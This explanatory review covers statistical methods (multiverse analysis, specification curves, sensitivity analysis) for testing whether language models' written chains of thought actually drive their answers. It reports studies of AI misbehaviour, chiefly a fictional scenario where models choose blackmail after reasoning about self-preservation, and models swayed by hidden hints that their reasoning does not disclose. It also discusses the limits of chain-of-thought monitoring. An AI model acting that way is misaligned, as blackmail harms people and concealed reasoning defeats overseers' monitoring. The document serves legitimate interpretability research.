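# Testing whether a model's stated reasoning drives its answers with specification curves and sensitivity analysis

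## The question and the statistical methods

Large language models often write out some working, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer a question. Suppose a model is asked what twelve pens cost at £2 for three, with a quarter off. It writes that twelve pens make four groups of three, four groups cost £8, a quarter of £8 is £2, and £8 less £2 leaves £6. Then it answers £6. The steps are correct and lead to the answer, but that doesn't show that they produced it. The model may have needed every line to get to £6, or its internal computation may have produced £6 before it wrote the first line, in which case the steps made no difference.

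Researchers test this by altering the written reasoning. They can cut it short, say after the second step, and ask for the answer immediately (truncation, also called early answering). They can change "£8" to "£9" in the second step and see whether the answer changes to £6.75. They can also have the model rewrite everything after a certain point many times and count the answers. Researchers must decide where to cut, what to put in place of the old text and what counts as a changed answer. Usually several choices are defensible, and they can give different results. Social scientists have worked on this problem for decades, and their methods (multiverse analysis, specification curves and sensitivity analysis) can be adapted to tests of written reasoning.

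### Faithfulness and causal dependence

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation of a model faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. For a chain of thought, faithfulness is how accurately the written reasoning represents the process that produced the answer. They separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The four steps about the pens are very plausible, but their plausibility is not evidence that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and a determined search will nearly always find a case where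 it is wrong.

Nobody can measure faithfulness directly. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) points out that there is no gold metric without a ground truth for the model's underlying reasoning, and that existing metrics are only proxies. If researchers knew the true reasoning process in even a few hundred cases, they could check each test against those cases and discard the inaccurate tests.

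These methods can measure causal dependence, which means whether changing the written reasoning changes the answer. Some kinds of faithfulness require it. If the claim is that the model reached £6 by working through its four lines, then the answer has to depend on those lines. But causal dependence is not enough to show faithfulness. Removing the second step might change the answer only because the model was copying a number from it, regardless of what the rest of the sentence meant.

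Whether a model's reasoning mentions an influence is a separate question from whether that reasoning affects the answer. In a hint test, researchers plant a hint in the prompt ("a professor thinks the answer is B") and check whether a model swayed by it mentions the hint in its reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, combined this test with tests of causal dependence. In three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought behind swayed answers did not mention the hint. When the researchers replaced those chains of thought with three dots, more than a fifth of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one. They also took reasoning that a model had written under the professor hint, without mentioning it, and placed it after the same question with no hint. The probability of the hinted answer still shifted for every model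 and task. So reasoning that never mentions a hint can carry part of its influence. However, the language model that judged whether reasoning mentioned the hint was right only 36% of the time when it reported a mention, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the test with the dots on reasoning that contained no hint words, and their conclusion held.

Conversely, models can state a reason that has almost no effect on their decisions. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied a fictional scenario in which models decide to blackmail someone, sometimes after writing that their own survival comes first. When the researchers regenerated the text until this idea no longer reappeared, the decisions hardly changed.

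### Choices that readers do not see

An analytic choice is a decision among several available ways to run or score a test. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) varied one such choice, the classifier used to decide whether a model's reasoning acknowledged a planted hint. Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 chains of thought from 12 models, all from cases where the hint had changed the answer. The acknowledgment rate was 74.4% with a program that searches for set phrases, 82.6% with the same program backed by a panel of three language models, and 69.7% with a single model, Claude Sonnet 4. If Young had used only one classifier, readers could not have known how much the rate depended on that choice.

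A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary if someone drew a new sample and repeated the same analysis, so it does not capture the effect of changing the classifier. For a proportion *p* from *n* independent cases it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which for 74.4% of 10,276 cases comes to 0.43 percentage points. The true standard error is probably larger, since the cases share 498 questions and 12 models and so are not independent. The gap between the highest and lowest classifiers' estimates is 12.9 points, about thirty times the calculated standard error. Collecting more cases would shrink the standard error but leave the gap roughly the same.

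In *Nonstandard Errors*, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) measured this second kind of uncertainty in finance by giving 164 research teams the same 17 years of trading data and the same hypotheses, one of which was that market efficiency had not changed over time. The median team found a fall of 1.1% a year, and the middle half of the estimates spanned 6.7 percentage points. The median standard error was 2.5 points. In a bell-shaped distribution with that standard error, the middle half would span only 1.35 × 2.5, or 3.4 points, so the teams' estimates varied about twice as much as their standard errors implied.

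Researchers in other fields have run similar exercises. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes one in which 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on one brain-imaging dataset and no two teams prepared the data in the same way. In another, 73 teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy, and their results varied widely. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the immigration study tested several hypotheses rather than one, since its outcomes ranged from healthcare to pensions to housing. The objection is a good one, and it also applies to Young's classifiers. The phrase-searching program looks for a mention of the hint, while Young intended the Claude judge to assess whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. Part of the 12.9 points therefore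 comes from measuring different things. A spread of results is evidence of fragility only to the extent that the options are meant to estimate the same quantity, which statisticians call the estimand.

Careful reviewers probably could not detect selective reporting from a finished report. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had AI agents analyse the same data under opposing stated beliefs, such as for and against immigration. Each agent fitted 100 candidate models and reported one. Agents with opposing beliefs reported different, often contradictory, conclusions, but 137 of the 160 reports passed a methodological review by another AI system. In a sample of 40 reports, 31 were passed by most of the human experts who read them. Most of the reported analyses were sound, and the reviewers could not see the other 99 models each agent had fitted. Miao and colleagues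 note that a p-value does not protect against this either, because its calculation treats the reported analysis as fixed.

### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

Sara Steegen and colleagues introduced multiverse analysis in 2016, in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. Researchers must exclude, transform and code raw data before analyzing them, and there is usually more than one reasonable way to do so. A multiverse analysis is run on every dataset that reasonable processing could produce. Steegen and colleagues tried this on a published finding that fertility affects women's religiosity differently depending on whether the women are single. Five processing choices, such as which days of the cycle count as fertile, gave 120 consistent combinations for the first of two studies. The original combination had produced a p-value of 0.012, but only 7 of the 120 combinations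 produced one below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

A specification is one complete combination of analytic choices, and it yields one estimate. The multiverse is the set of all specifications that researchers consider defensible. Steegen and colleagues varied only the processing of data, but the name has since spread to the whole family of methods, a usage that Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Multicurious*. Their example has three ways to measure a variable, two ways to process the data, three statistical models and two ways to fit them, which makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 specifications. A test of written reasoning with three places to cut, two kinds of replacement text, three ways to prompt for the final answer and two scoring rules also has 36. Krähmer and Young (2026) calculate in *Visualizing vastness* that ten choices with two options each give 1,024. They also insist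 that a multiverse begins with a target estimand, which partly answers Engzell's objection.

A specification curve displays and tests the estimates from a set of reasonable specifications. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, proposed sorting the estimates by size, plotting them above a grid that marks the choices behind each one, and then testing the whole set jointly against chance. They include a specification only if it fits the theory, is expected to be statistically valid and does not duplicate another. In their best-known example, they examined a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They found 1,728 reasonable ways to analyse the storm data. Most of the estimates had the predicted sign, but only 37 were statistically significant. A curve can show whether two researchers disagree about which specifications are valid, or agree and have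 merely reported different specifications from the same set, though Simonsohn and colleagues do not expect it to settle disagreements about validity.

### Three things called sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis measures how far a conclusion depends on choices, or on assumptions that nobody can check directly. The term covers three different activities, which a small invented example helps distinguish. Suppose researchers edit one step in each of many chains of thought and compare the results with control runs, which continue from the same point without the edit and so show how often the answer changes by chance. As replacements, they try both text the model could plausibly have written at that point (an on-policy edit, in the terms of Macar and colleagues) and text it would not have written (an off-policy edit). They also try two ways of handling runs that end without an answer. The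 table shows how much more often the answer changed after an edit than in the control runs, in percentage points.

| | Missing answers dropped | Missing answers counted as changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Off-policy edit | 10 | 14 |
| On-policy edit | 30 | 34 |

The first activity is to vary the choices and look at the results. Here the results range from 10 to 34 points. All are positive, which supports the conclusion that the step matters, but the range is too wide to support any claim about how much it matters. Short and colleagues note that some writers use "sensitivity analysis" as another name for multiverse analysis in this sense.

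The second is to divide the variance in the estimates among the choices. The four estimates have a mean of 22 and a variance of 104. Switching the kind of edit moves the average by 20 points, which accounts for 100 of the 104. Switching the treatment of missing answers moves it by 4 points, which accounts for the other 4. The kind of edit therefore accounts for about 96% of the variance, so it is the choice worth debating.

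The third concerns assumptions that every specification shares. All four estimates rest on the assumption that an edit changes the answer through the meaning of the edited step. But any interruption might change some answers, whatever the new text says. Researchers ask how wrong the assumption would have to be to overturn the conclusion. If interruption alone added 10 points, it would account for all of the lowest estimate; if it added 34, it would account for all four. Varying the choices in the table cannot reveal such an error, because every cell contains it. A negative control can give indirect evidence. This is an edit that should not change the answer if the test works as intended, such as rewording "four groups cost £8" as "the price of four groups is £8".

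### Fixed datasets and new model runs

In the social sciences, specifications usually reanalyse one fixed dataset. All 1,728 hurricane analyses used the same record of storms, and adding another mainly took a little computing time. Some choices in tests of written reasoning can also be varied without collecting new data. Young's three classifiers all worked on stored text, and having Claude judge the entire collection cost $48.99.

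Many other choices require the researcher to run the model again, because a different cutting point or replacement sentence changes what the model writes next. Macar and colleagues generated 100 continuations for each sentence they studied in the blackmail scenario. At that rate, the four steps about the pens would need 400 continuations, and a set of 200 such problems would need 80,000, for one kind of edit and before any control runs. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Making Uncertainty Visible* that a multiverse multiplies the already high costs of using language models. They advise researchers to choose a small set of important combinations and register it in advance. They also list a closer precedent for tests of this kind, the "multiverse-of-methods" analysis, which compares datasets from studies that collected their data in different ways.

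New runs also add noise. If each specification has its own model runs, two estimates can differ by chance alone, whereas specifications that use the same storms share the same chance variation in the storm record. Suppose the true rate of changed answers is 30% under both specifications, and each gets 100 independent runs. The difference between their estimates then has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so a gap of five points between neighbours on the curve would be weak evidence of a real difference. A researcher who can pay for more runs can make this noise as small as necessary, but nobody studying hurricanes can collect more storms at will.

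## How truncation, editing and resampling tests work

Tests of causal dependence differ in what researchers alter and in whether the model may write more reasoning before it answers. After an edit, a model can correct the altered reasoning in writing if it is allowed to continue, but only internally if it must answer immediately.

### The four tests of 2023

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes four tests that later researchers have copied, modified and criticised. Lanham and colleagues ran them on one 175-billion-parameter model, trained with human feedback to act as a helpful assistant, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions that ranged from grade-school science (ARC Easy) to algebra word problems (AQuA). For each question, the model wrote 100 chains of thought, sampled at a temperature of 0.8 so that they varied. The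 researchers then added a fixed request for the single most likely answer and recorded the probability the model gave to each option. A program split the chains into sentences, each counted as one step. The average chain had four steps, and 89% had between three and six.

The truncation test checks for post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes when its answer is already settled. Researchers cut each chain of thought after every sentence in turn, starting with an empty chain, and ask the model for its answer immediately. They then record how often this answer matches the one it gives after the complete chain.

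Lanham and colleagues reduced these results to a single number, the area over the curve. They plotted the match rate against the share of the chain the model had seen, then measured the area between that curve and the 100% line. Suppose the chains about the pens have four sentences, and the answer matches in 40% of cases with no reasoning, 50% after one sentence, 70% after two, 90% after three and 100% after all four. With straight lines between these points, the area under the curve is 0.70 and the area over it is 0.30. A score of 0 would mean that cutting never changed the answer. They calculated the area separately for each chain length, then averaged the areas, giving more weight to more common lengths. If 60% of chains had four sentences and scored 0.30, and the other 40% had five sentences and scored 0.40, the task would score 0.34.

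The result also depends on whether the average includes the last point on the curve, which is always 100% because a complete chain matches itself. Including it gives 0.30, while averaging only the other four points gives 0.375.

The researchers also tested for post-hoc reasoning by inserting mistakes. They had a version of the model without the human-feedback training rewrite one sentence of the reasoning so that it contained an error. They then replaced the original sentence with the mistaken one, discarded everything after it and let the original model continue reasoning before it answered. They judged that at least 80% of the rewritten sentences contained a plausible mistake, so up to a fifth of the edits may have been weaker than intended.

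In a multiple-choice test, the measured effect of a mistake depends partly on which wrong answers the question offers, as an example from Lanham and colleagues shows. In an invented population, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of everyone owns at least four. The mistaken sentence changed 24% to 20%. The model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as choosing the closest option, but 7.2% is closer to 6%. If the model had chosen 7.2%, the test would have recorded no effect, even though the mistake had carried through the whole calculation.

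The table gives the area over the curve for truncation and for inserted mistakes, with the model's accuracy for comparison.

| Task | Truncation | Inserted mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AQuA | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
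| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

Both tests rank the tasks in almost the same order, which is good evidence that the differences between tasks are real. The sizes of the scores are harder to interpret. Every task scores higher with mistakes than with truncation, perhaps partly because a false statement pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer, while truncation only removes support for the right one. But the model also wrote new text after each mistake, and at a temperature of 0.8 new text sometimes leads to a different answer by chance. Lanham and colleagues compared the new answers with the original ones, not with control runs, so their results don't show how much of ARC Easy's score of 0.07 is due to chance.

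The scores measure causal dependence and are also a poor guide to whether reasoning helps, which needs a separate measurement. LogiQA has the second-highest scores, but reasoning raised accuracy there by only one point. On HellaSwag, reasoning changed a fair number of answers and lowered accuracy.

The paraphrase test checked whether a model stores information in its punctuation or choice of words, where human readers would not see it. A language model reworded the first sentence of a chain, then the first two, and so on, without access to the question. The original model then continued from each reworded version and answered. The researchers did not reword whole chains, because the last sentences usually state the answer and any accurate paraphrase would keep it. Accuracy hardly changed, but it is a less sensitive measure than the match rate. If rewording turned ten right answers wrong and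 ten wrong answers right, accuracy would stay the same even though twenty answers had changed.

In the filler test, the researchers replaced the chain with rows of dots to test whether reasoning helps because longer text allows more computation. They tried lengths from zero up to the longest of the 100 chains for each question. Accuracy did not rise on any task, and it fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, possibly because such text was rare in the model's training data. Any edit can likewise change an answer because the new text is unusual, even if the old text was unnecessary.

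Lanham and colleagues intended each of the four tests to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, and they did not treat any of them as conclusive. They acknowledged that without a ground truth they could not say how much weight each test deserved.

### Resampling from a sentence onward

Because a model's answer can change by chance, Macar and colleagues compared distributions of outcomes instead of judging each chain against its own answer. In the blackmail scenario, they took 20 chains that ended in blackmail from each of four models. For each sentence in a chain, they deleted that sentence and everything after it, then had the model continue from that point 100 times. Another language model sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

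Many continuations begin with nearly the same sentence as before, and these reveal nothing about what happens without it. Macar and colleagues converted each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding) and calculated how similar the old and new sentences were. They kept only the runs in which the similarity was below the median. The importance of sentence *Sᵢ* is then

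importance(*Sᵢ*) = *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*a*) ln(*P*(*a*)/*Q*(*a*)),

where *Q* is the distribution of outcomes with the sentence in place, *P* is the distribution when a dissimilar sentence replaces it, and the sum runs over the possible outcomes *a*. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose there are only two outcomes, and replacing a sentence lowers the rate of blackmail from 60% to 40%. The importance is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.08.

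The score does not show in which direction a sentence pushed the decision, because a rise from 40% to 60% would also give 0.08. In a separate study of a model making yes-or-no decisions about job applicants, Macar and colleagues instead used the signed change in the rate of yes answers. Estimates of the divergence cannot fall below zero, so chance differences between two sets of runs bias them upwards. A small positive score is therefore not in itself evidence of an effect.

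A model may also bring a deleted idea back later. If researchers delete "four groups cost £8", the model may write "4 × £2 = £8" two lines further down, and the answer will survive even if it depends entirely on that sum. Macar and colleagues measured this persistence, which they call resilience, with a loop:

1. Delete the target sentence and everything after it, and have the model continue.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is most similar to the target.
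3. If its similarity is above the threshold, delete the text from that sentence onward, have the model continue again and return to step 2.
4. Stop when no sufficiently similar sentence appears, or after a maximum number of rounds.

The resilience score is the number of rounds the idea survived. Sentences about self-preservation lasted about one to four rounds, the fewest of any type in all four models.

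The researchers then recalculated importance using only the runs in which the idea never returned, a version they call counterfactual++ importance. All types of sentence had looked about equally important under the basic formula, but under this stricter one, sentences that form a plan stood out, and sentences about self-preservation scored only 0.001 to 0.003. For two equally likely outcomes, a divergence of that size corresponds to a shift of roughly two to four percentage points in their probabilities.

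The stricter formula comes closer to measuring what most readers mean by removing a reason. However, it selects runs by what happened after the edit, and runs in which the removed idea never returns may differ from the others in further ways, such as being shorter or turning early towards another plan. Part of the measured difference would then come from those features. Both formulas also depend on one embedding model and a relative threshold, so the same replacement sentence could count as different in one collection of chains and similar in another.

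### On-policy and off-policy edits

Macar and colleagues also tested whether it matters where a replacement sentence comes from. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, at the five most important positions in each chain. They wrote some of the off-policy sentences themselves and took the rest from other models' reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in a different context. For the on-policy edits, they had the model generate many possible next sentences at each position and kept those whose embeddings matched the intended meaning.

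Off-policy sentences mostly had near-zero effects on the final decision. On-policy sentences had much larger effects and for some targets eliminated blackmail. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions. It also held when an AI agent with access to the model's word probabilities wrote the off-policy sentences, which suggests that making an edit more probable is not enough to make it affect the decision as the model's own text does.

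The handwritten and model-generated sentences also differed in content. One handwritten expression of doubt, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", would fit almost anywhere, while one that the model produced, "However, that's speculative", refers to a particular guess in the sentence before it. Some of the advantage of on-policy edits may come from this more specific content.

The comparison also depends on what the researchers scored. They looked at the final decision and used the 128 characters on either side of each insertion to judge whether the model had changed its plan. They repeated this on mathematics problems, where they also scored each insertion's effect from 0 to 5.

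| Source of inserted sentence | Plan changed, blackmail (%) | Plan changed, whistleblowing (%) | Plan changed, mathematics (%) | Average effect, mathematics (0–5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by researchers | 64.7 | 78.5 | 64.7 | 3.49 |
| Another model | 64.2 | 70.5 | 49.9 | 3.59 |
| Same model, other context | 62.0 | 77.8 | 48.6 | 3.54 |
| Resampled (on-policy) | 67.4 | 87.4 | 55.1 | 3.84 |

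In the blackmail scenario, on-policy sentences changed the immediate plan only slightly more often than handwritten ones, despite the large gap in final decisions. In mathematics, handwritten sentences changed the plan most often but had the lowest average effect. A researcher could have argued for either kind of edit by reporting only one of these measures.

Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes written by a different version of the model, so their edits were off-policy. On AQuA's algebra problems, these mistakes changed roughly half the answers, averaged over positions (a score of 0.52), although the blackmail results suggest that off-policy edits should have little effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics may depend less on context than changes to a strategy do. If so, researchers cannot adjust for the weakness of off-policy edits in the same way everywhere,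 and have to compare off-policy and on-policy edits in each domain they study.

### Corrupting, swapping and unlearning single steps

Other designs isolate one step without sampling 100 continuations. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) combined editing with truncation. They corrupted one step, for example by changing "15 × 2 = 30 eggs" to "15 × 2 = 32 eggs", deleted all later steps and examined the model's answer. They tested three models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters on bracket matching, logic and grade-school arithmetic, with 100 examples per task.

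They accepted an edit only if it changed the length by at most two tokens (word fragments) and kept the text's perplexity within 1.5 times the original for arithmetic, or 3.5 times for the other tasks. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so a sharp rise indicates that the edit reads unnaturally. Because the limits differ, differences in results between tasks may partly reflect how natural the edits were.

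Instead of counting changed answers, Ye and colleagues measured lost confidence. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The margin *m* is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of its strongest rival, and the score for a corrupted step is

100 × (*m*(clean) − *m*(corrupted)) / |*m*(clean)|.

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. If it falls from 4 to −2, putting a wrong answer ahead, the score is 150. A negative score means the corruption increased the correct answer's margin.

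Ye and colleagues first divide each margin by a constant, the typical spread of the model's logits, which they say makes different models comparable. This step doesn't affect the scores, because the same constant divides both margins and cancels. Listing it as an analytic choice would only add duplicates to the multiverse. Their use of only the first token for longer answers does matter. If an edit changed the answer about the pens from £6 to £6.75, the first token could stay the same, and the score would not reflect the change.

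On arithmetic, the average scores were 97 for Llama, 96 for DeepSeek-Coder and 61 for Gemma. On logic, they were 21, 84 and −52. All three models got at least 99% of the logic problems right, so models with nearly equal accuracy can respond to the same kind of damage in opposite ways.

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may mean either that the model does not rely on the corrupted step or that the earlier steps were already enough. A high score is also ambiguous. If researchers corrupt the second line about the pens and delete the third and fourth, the answer may change because the discount is missing, even if the error had no effect. Cutting an uncorrupted chain at the same place would separate the effect of the error from the effect of the cut.

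The same caution applies to what they call the reasoning horizon, the position where corruption does the most damage. They place it 70–85% of the way through a chain and suggest that later steps contribute little. The positions in their table vary more widely, from step 5 of 8 in arithmetic to the last of 16 steps in logic, where two of the three models had no later steps to discard.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the model's internal states to choose which steps to test. At each step they estimated the probability the model already gave the correct answer, and checked whether the text had stated that answer. They called a step confabulated if the estimate and the text disagreed and the probability hardly moved, since the model seemed to keep writing without revising its answer. They cut 2,088 chains at a confabulated step and asked the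 model for the answer. As controls, they cut the same chains one or two steps away and at a random step.

Cutting the chain at the confabulated step gave accuracy 2.8 percentage points higher than cutting nearby and 7.8 points higher than cutting at random. Differences in difficulty between questions cannot explain this, because all three cuts come from the same chain, but the way the researchers chose the step might. When a chain had several confabulated steps, they used the one where the correct answer had the highest probability, and a model should answer well when the chain is cut there, whatever the step contains. Compared with the nearby cut, which is the fairer control, cutting at the confabulated step raised accuracy by 8.0 points on one set of logic puzzles, made almost no difference on competition mathematics, and lowered accuracy by 4.5 points on the logic task that Ye and colleagues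 also used, though that drop could be chance.

Li and colleagues also tried a step swap, in which they replaced one step with text of the same length from a chain about another question and left the rest of the chain in place. In 1,733 chains, swapping out a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Swapping out a neighbouring step lowered it by 2.0 points, and a random step by 2.1. This supports their claim that confabulated steps matter less than others. But swapping out even a random step lowered accuracy by only about two points, probably because the surviving text often contained the answer or enough to rebuild it. A small effect in a step swap is therefore weak evidence that the step played no part when the model first wrote the chain.

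The edits described so far change only the text. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a basic flaw, because a model can restore a deleted fact from what it learned in training, and an inserted error can make it follow the text when it would otherwise have reasoned differently. They changed the model instead. After it had written a chain of thought, they trained it for five rounds to make one sentence of that chain less probable, with a penalty to discourage other changes. Then they asked the original and altered models for a direct answer without written reasoning and compared the two answers. They repeated this for each sentence, starting from the original model each time.

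Such training could simply damage the model, so they included checks. On ARC Challenge, the training lowered the probability of the target sentence by 31% to 72% on average, depending on which of four small models they trained. Between 96% and 99.5% of answers to 20 unrelated questions stayed the same, and scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 0.3 points.

Tutek and colleagues score the results in two ways. The hard score counts a whole chain as faithful if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer. The soft score measures how much unlearning each step lowers the probability of the original answer. If unlearning a step lowers that probability from 0.80 to 0.55, the soft score is 0.25, but the answer has not changed, so that step does not make the chain count as faithful under the hard score.

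They regard the hard score as a lower bound on faithfulness, because an unchanged answer may only mean that the unlearning failed or that the model had another valid route to the answer. That holds only if accidental changes are rare. If unlearning a step alters 2% of answers by accident, about the rate on unrelated questions for two of the four models, then a five-step chain has a probability of 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%, of being counted as faithful because of accidental changes alone. The probability is higher for longer chains.

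Unlearning and truncation have different estimands, so unlearning is not a better version of truncation and the two tests do not belong on one specification curve. Zaman and Srivastava point out that unlearning applies only where the model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. It therefore could not test a model that needs its four lines to reach £6, which would score high on truncation. A model that reaches £6 without those lines would score zero on truncation, but unlearning might show that it relies internally on the fact that four groups cost £8.

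### Models that can answer without writing

Truncation scores depend heavily on how well a model can answer without written reasoning. On ARC Easy, the model that Lanham and colleagues tested was right 96% of the time both with reasoning and without it. It must have answered at least 92% of the questions correctly both ways, so removing the entire chain could change at most about 8% of answers. Unless partial reasoning made the model less accurate than no reasoning did, the score could not have been much above 0.08. On AQuA, where accuracy was 28% without reasoning and 43% with it, far more answers could have changed.

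A model can therefore have a low truncation score and still pay close attention to its reasoning. If it can work out £6 in its head, it will answer £6 wherever researchers cut the chain. It may still answer £6.75 when they change £8 to £9, because it follows the text it finds. Truncation shows that the model doesn't need the written reasoning, while the edit shows that the reasoning influences its answer. Both results describe causal dependence, so a report that gives only one is easy to misread.

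Lanham and colleagues saw the effect of ability when they compared models of different sizes. To save computing time, they used only the empty chain and recorded how often the answer was the same with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. In a separate experiment on addition problems, answers matched more often for larger models and for easier sums. They concluded that larger models often produce less faithful reasoning, a finding that Bentham and colleagues later tried to replicate. The data are equally consistent with the narrower claim that larger models need the written steps less often.

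Recent models need written reasoning even less. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues report that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model (the version before fine-tuning) has lower perplexity, and that some architecture changes also help. Developers aim to lower perplexity in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, so this ability grows as a by-product of ordinary progress. The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and the ability to reason without a chain of thought. Truncation scores on any fixed set of questions will therefore tend to fall from one generation of models to the next, even if the models use their written reasoning in the same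 way whenever they need it.

Researchers can allow for this by reporting accuracy without reasoning alongside each truncation score, or by testing only questions the model cannot answer without reasoning. Restricting the questions limits the claim to cases where reasoning is necessary, and even then the reasoning may not be informative. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports intervention experiments on four models in which monitoring failed at three levels of necessity.

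The table lists the main choices that researchers fixed in each test and those that they varied.

| Test | Main choices fixed | Main choices varied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truncation (Lanham and colleagues) | Sentences as steps; one answer prompt; match with the original answer as the score | Cutting point; task; model size, for the empty chain only |
| Inserted mistakes (Lanham and colleagues) | One model to write the mistakes; comparison with the original answer, not a control run | Position of the mistake; task |
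| Paraphrase and filler (Lanham and colleagues) | One way of rewording; one filler symbol; accuracy as the score | Amount reworded; length of filler; task |
| Resampling (Macar and colleagues) | Temperature; embedding model; similarity threshold | Sentence; model; whether the deleted idea may return |
| Inserted sentences (Macar and colleagues) | Six intended meanings; window of text for judging changes of plan | Source of the sentence; important or random positions; scenario; final or immediate effect |
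| Corruption with truncation (Ye and colleagues) | No random sampling; one prompt format; correctly answered problems only; first token of the answer | Corrupted step; task; model |
| Paired truncation and step swap (Li and colleagues) | No random sampling; rule for picking the confabulated step | Chosen, nearby or random step; task; model; for swaps, accuracy or answer probability as the score |
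| Unlearning (Tutek and colleagues) | Unlearning method; five rounds of training; direct answers only | Unlearned step; learning rate; task; model; hard or soft score |

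## Studies in which the method changed the result

Most researchers who test written reasoning use only one option for nearly every methodological choice, so their results cannot show how much those choices matter. A few have returned to an existing test or dataset, changed one choice and got a different result. Both results can be correct if the old and new options estimate different quantities, so a changed result does not by itself make the original finding fragile.

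### Shuffling the answer options

Lanham and colleagues had found that models with about 13 billion parameters changed their answers more often, once they could reason in writing, than smaller or larger models did. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, tested whether this holds in three other families: Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion parameters), FLAN-T5 with its larger relative FLAN-UL2 (77 million to 20 billion), and Pythia DPO (70 million to 2.8 billion). They used the same eight sets of questions and the same score, which is the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought:

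*U* = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*a*(*x*) = *b*(*x*)].

Here *n* is the number of questions, *a*(*x*) is the answer to question *x* without reasoning, *b*(*x*) is the answer with reasoning, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Lanham and colleagues treated a high *U* as a sign of unfaithful reasoning, because the reasoning had made no difference.

A model can also get a high *U* by favouring one letter. In TruthfulQA, the correct option was always A. The smallest Pythia model got every question right without reasoning, but only 26% after the researchers shuffled the options. Bentham and colleagues therefore measured how often a model repeats its letter when it sees the same question with shuffled options, *x*′, again without reasoning:

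*N* = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*a*(*x*) = *a*(*x*′)].

Their normalised score is *U*/*N*.

The Pythia models' original scores showed a V-shaped pattern like the one Lanham and colleagues had found, but with the lowest point at 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion. Normalising made the V much shallower and gave the weakest models low scores instead of high ones. In a linear regression, accuracy explained 2.5% of the variance in the original score and 74% of the variance in the normalised one. Bentham and colleagues concluded that the score may mostly reflect accuracy.

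Some of that correlation is built into the formula. A model that always answers A has *U* = 1 and *N* = 1, so its normalised score is 1. A model that guesses at random among four options also scores 1, from 0.25/0.25. But a model that chooses by content picks the same letter only about a quarter of the time after the options are shuffled. If it gives the same answer with and without reasoning on 90% of questions, it scores 0.90/0.25 = 3.6. As models get better at choosing by content, *N* falls, which raises the normalised score regardless of what the reasoning contributes.

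Bentham and colleagues also tried a third version, which ordered the options differently for the answers with and without reasoning, so that a fixed preference for one letter no longer produced a match. The smallest Pythia model's score on AQuA fell from 99.6% to 24.0%, and the correlation with accuracy was even stronger (R² = 0.862). Part of this correlation is again arithmetic, because the score has little room to vary when accuracy is high or near chance. Llama 2 70B got about 91% of ARC Easy questions right both with and without reasoning, so its answers had to match on at least 82% of them, and they matched on 89%. A model that guesses among four options matches itself about 25% of the time.

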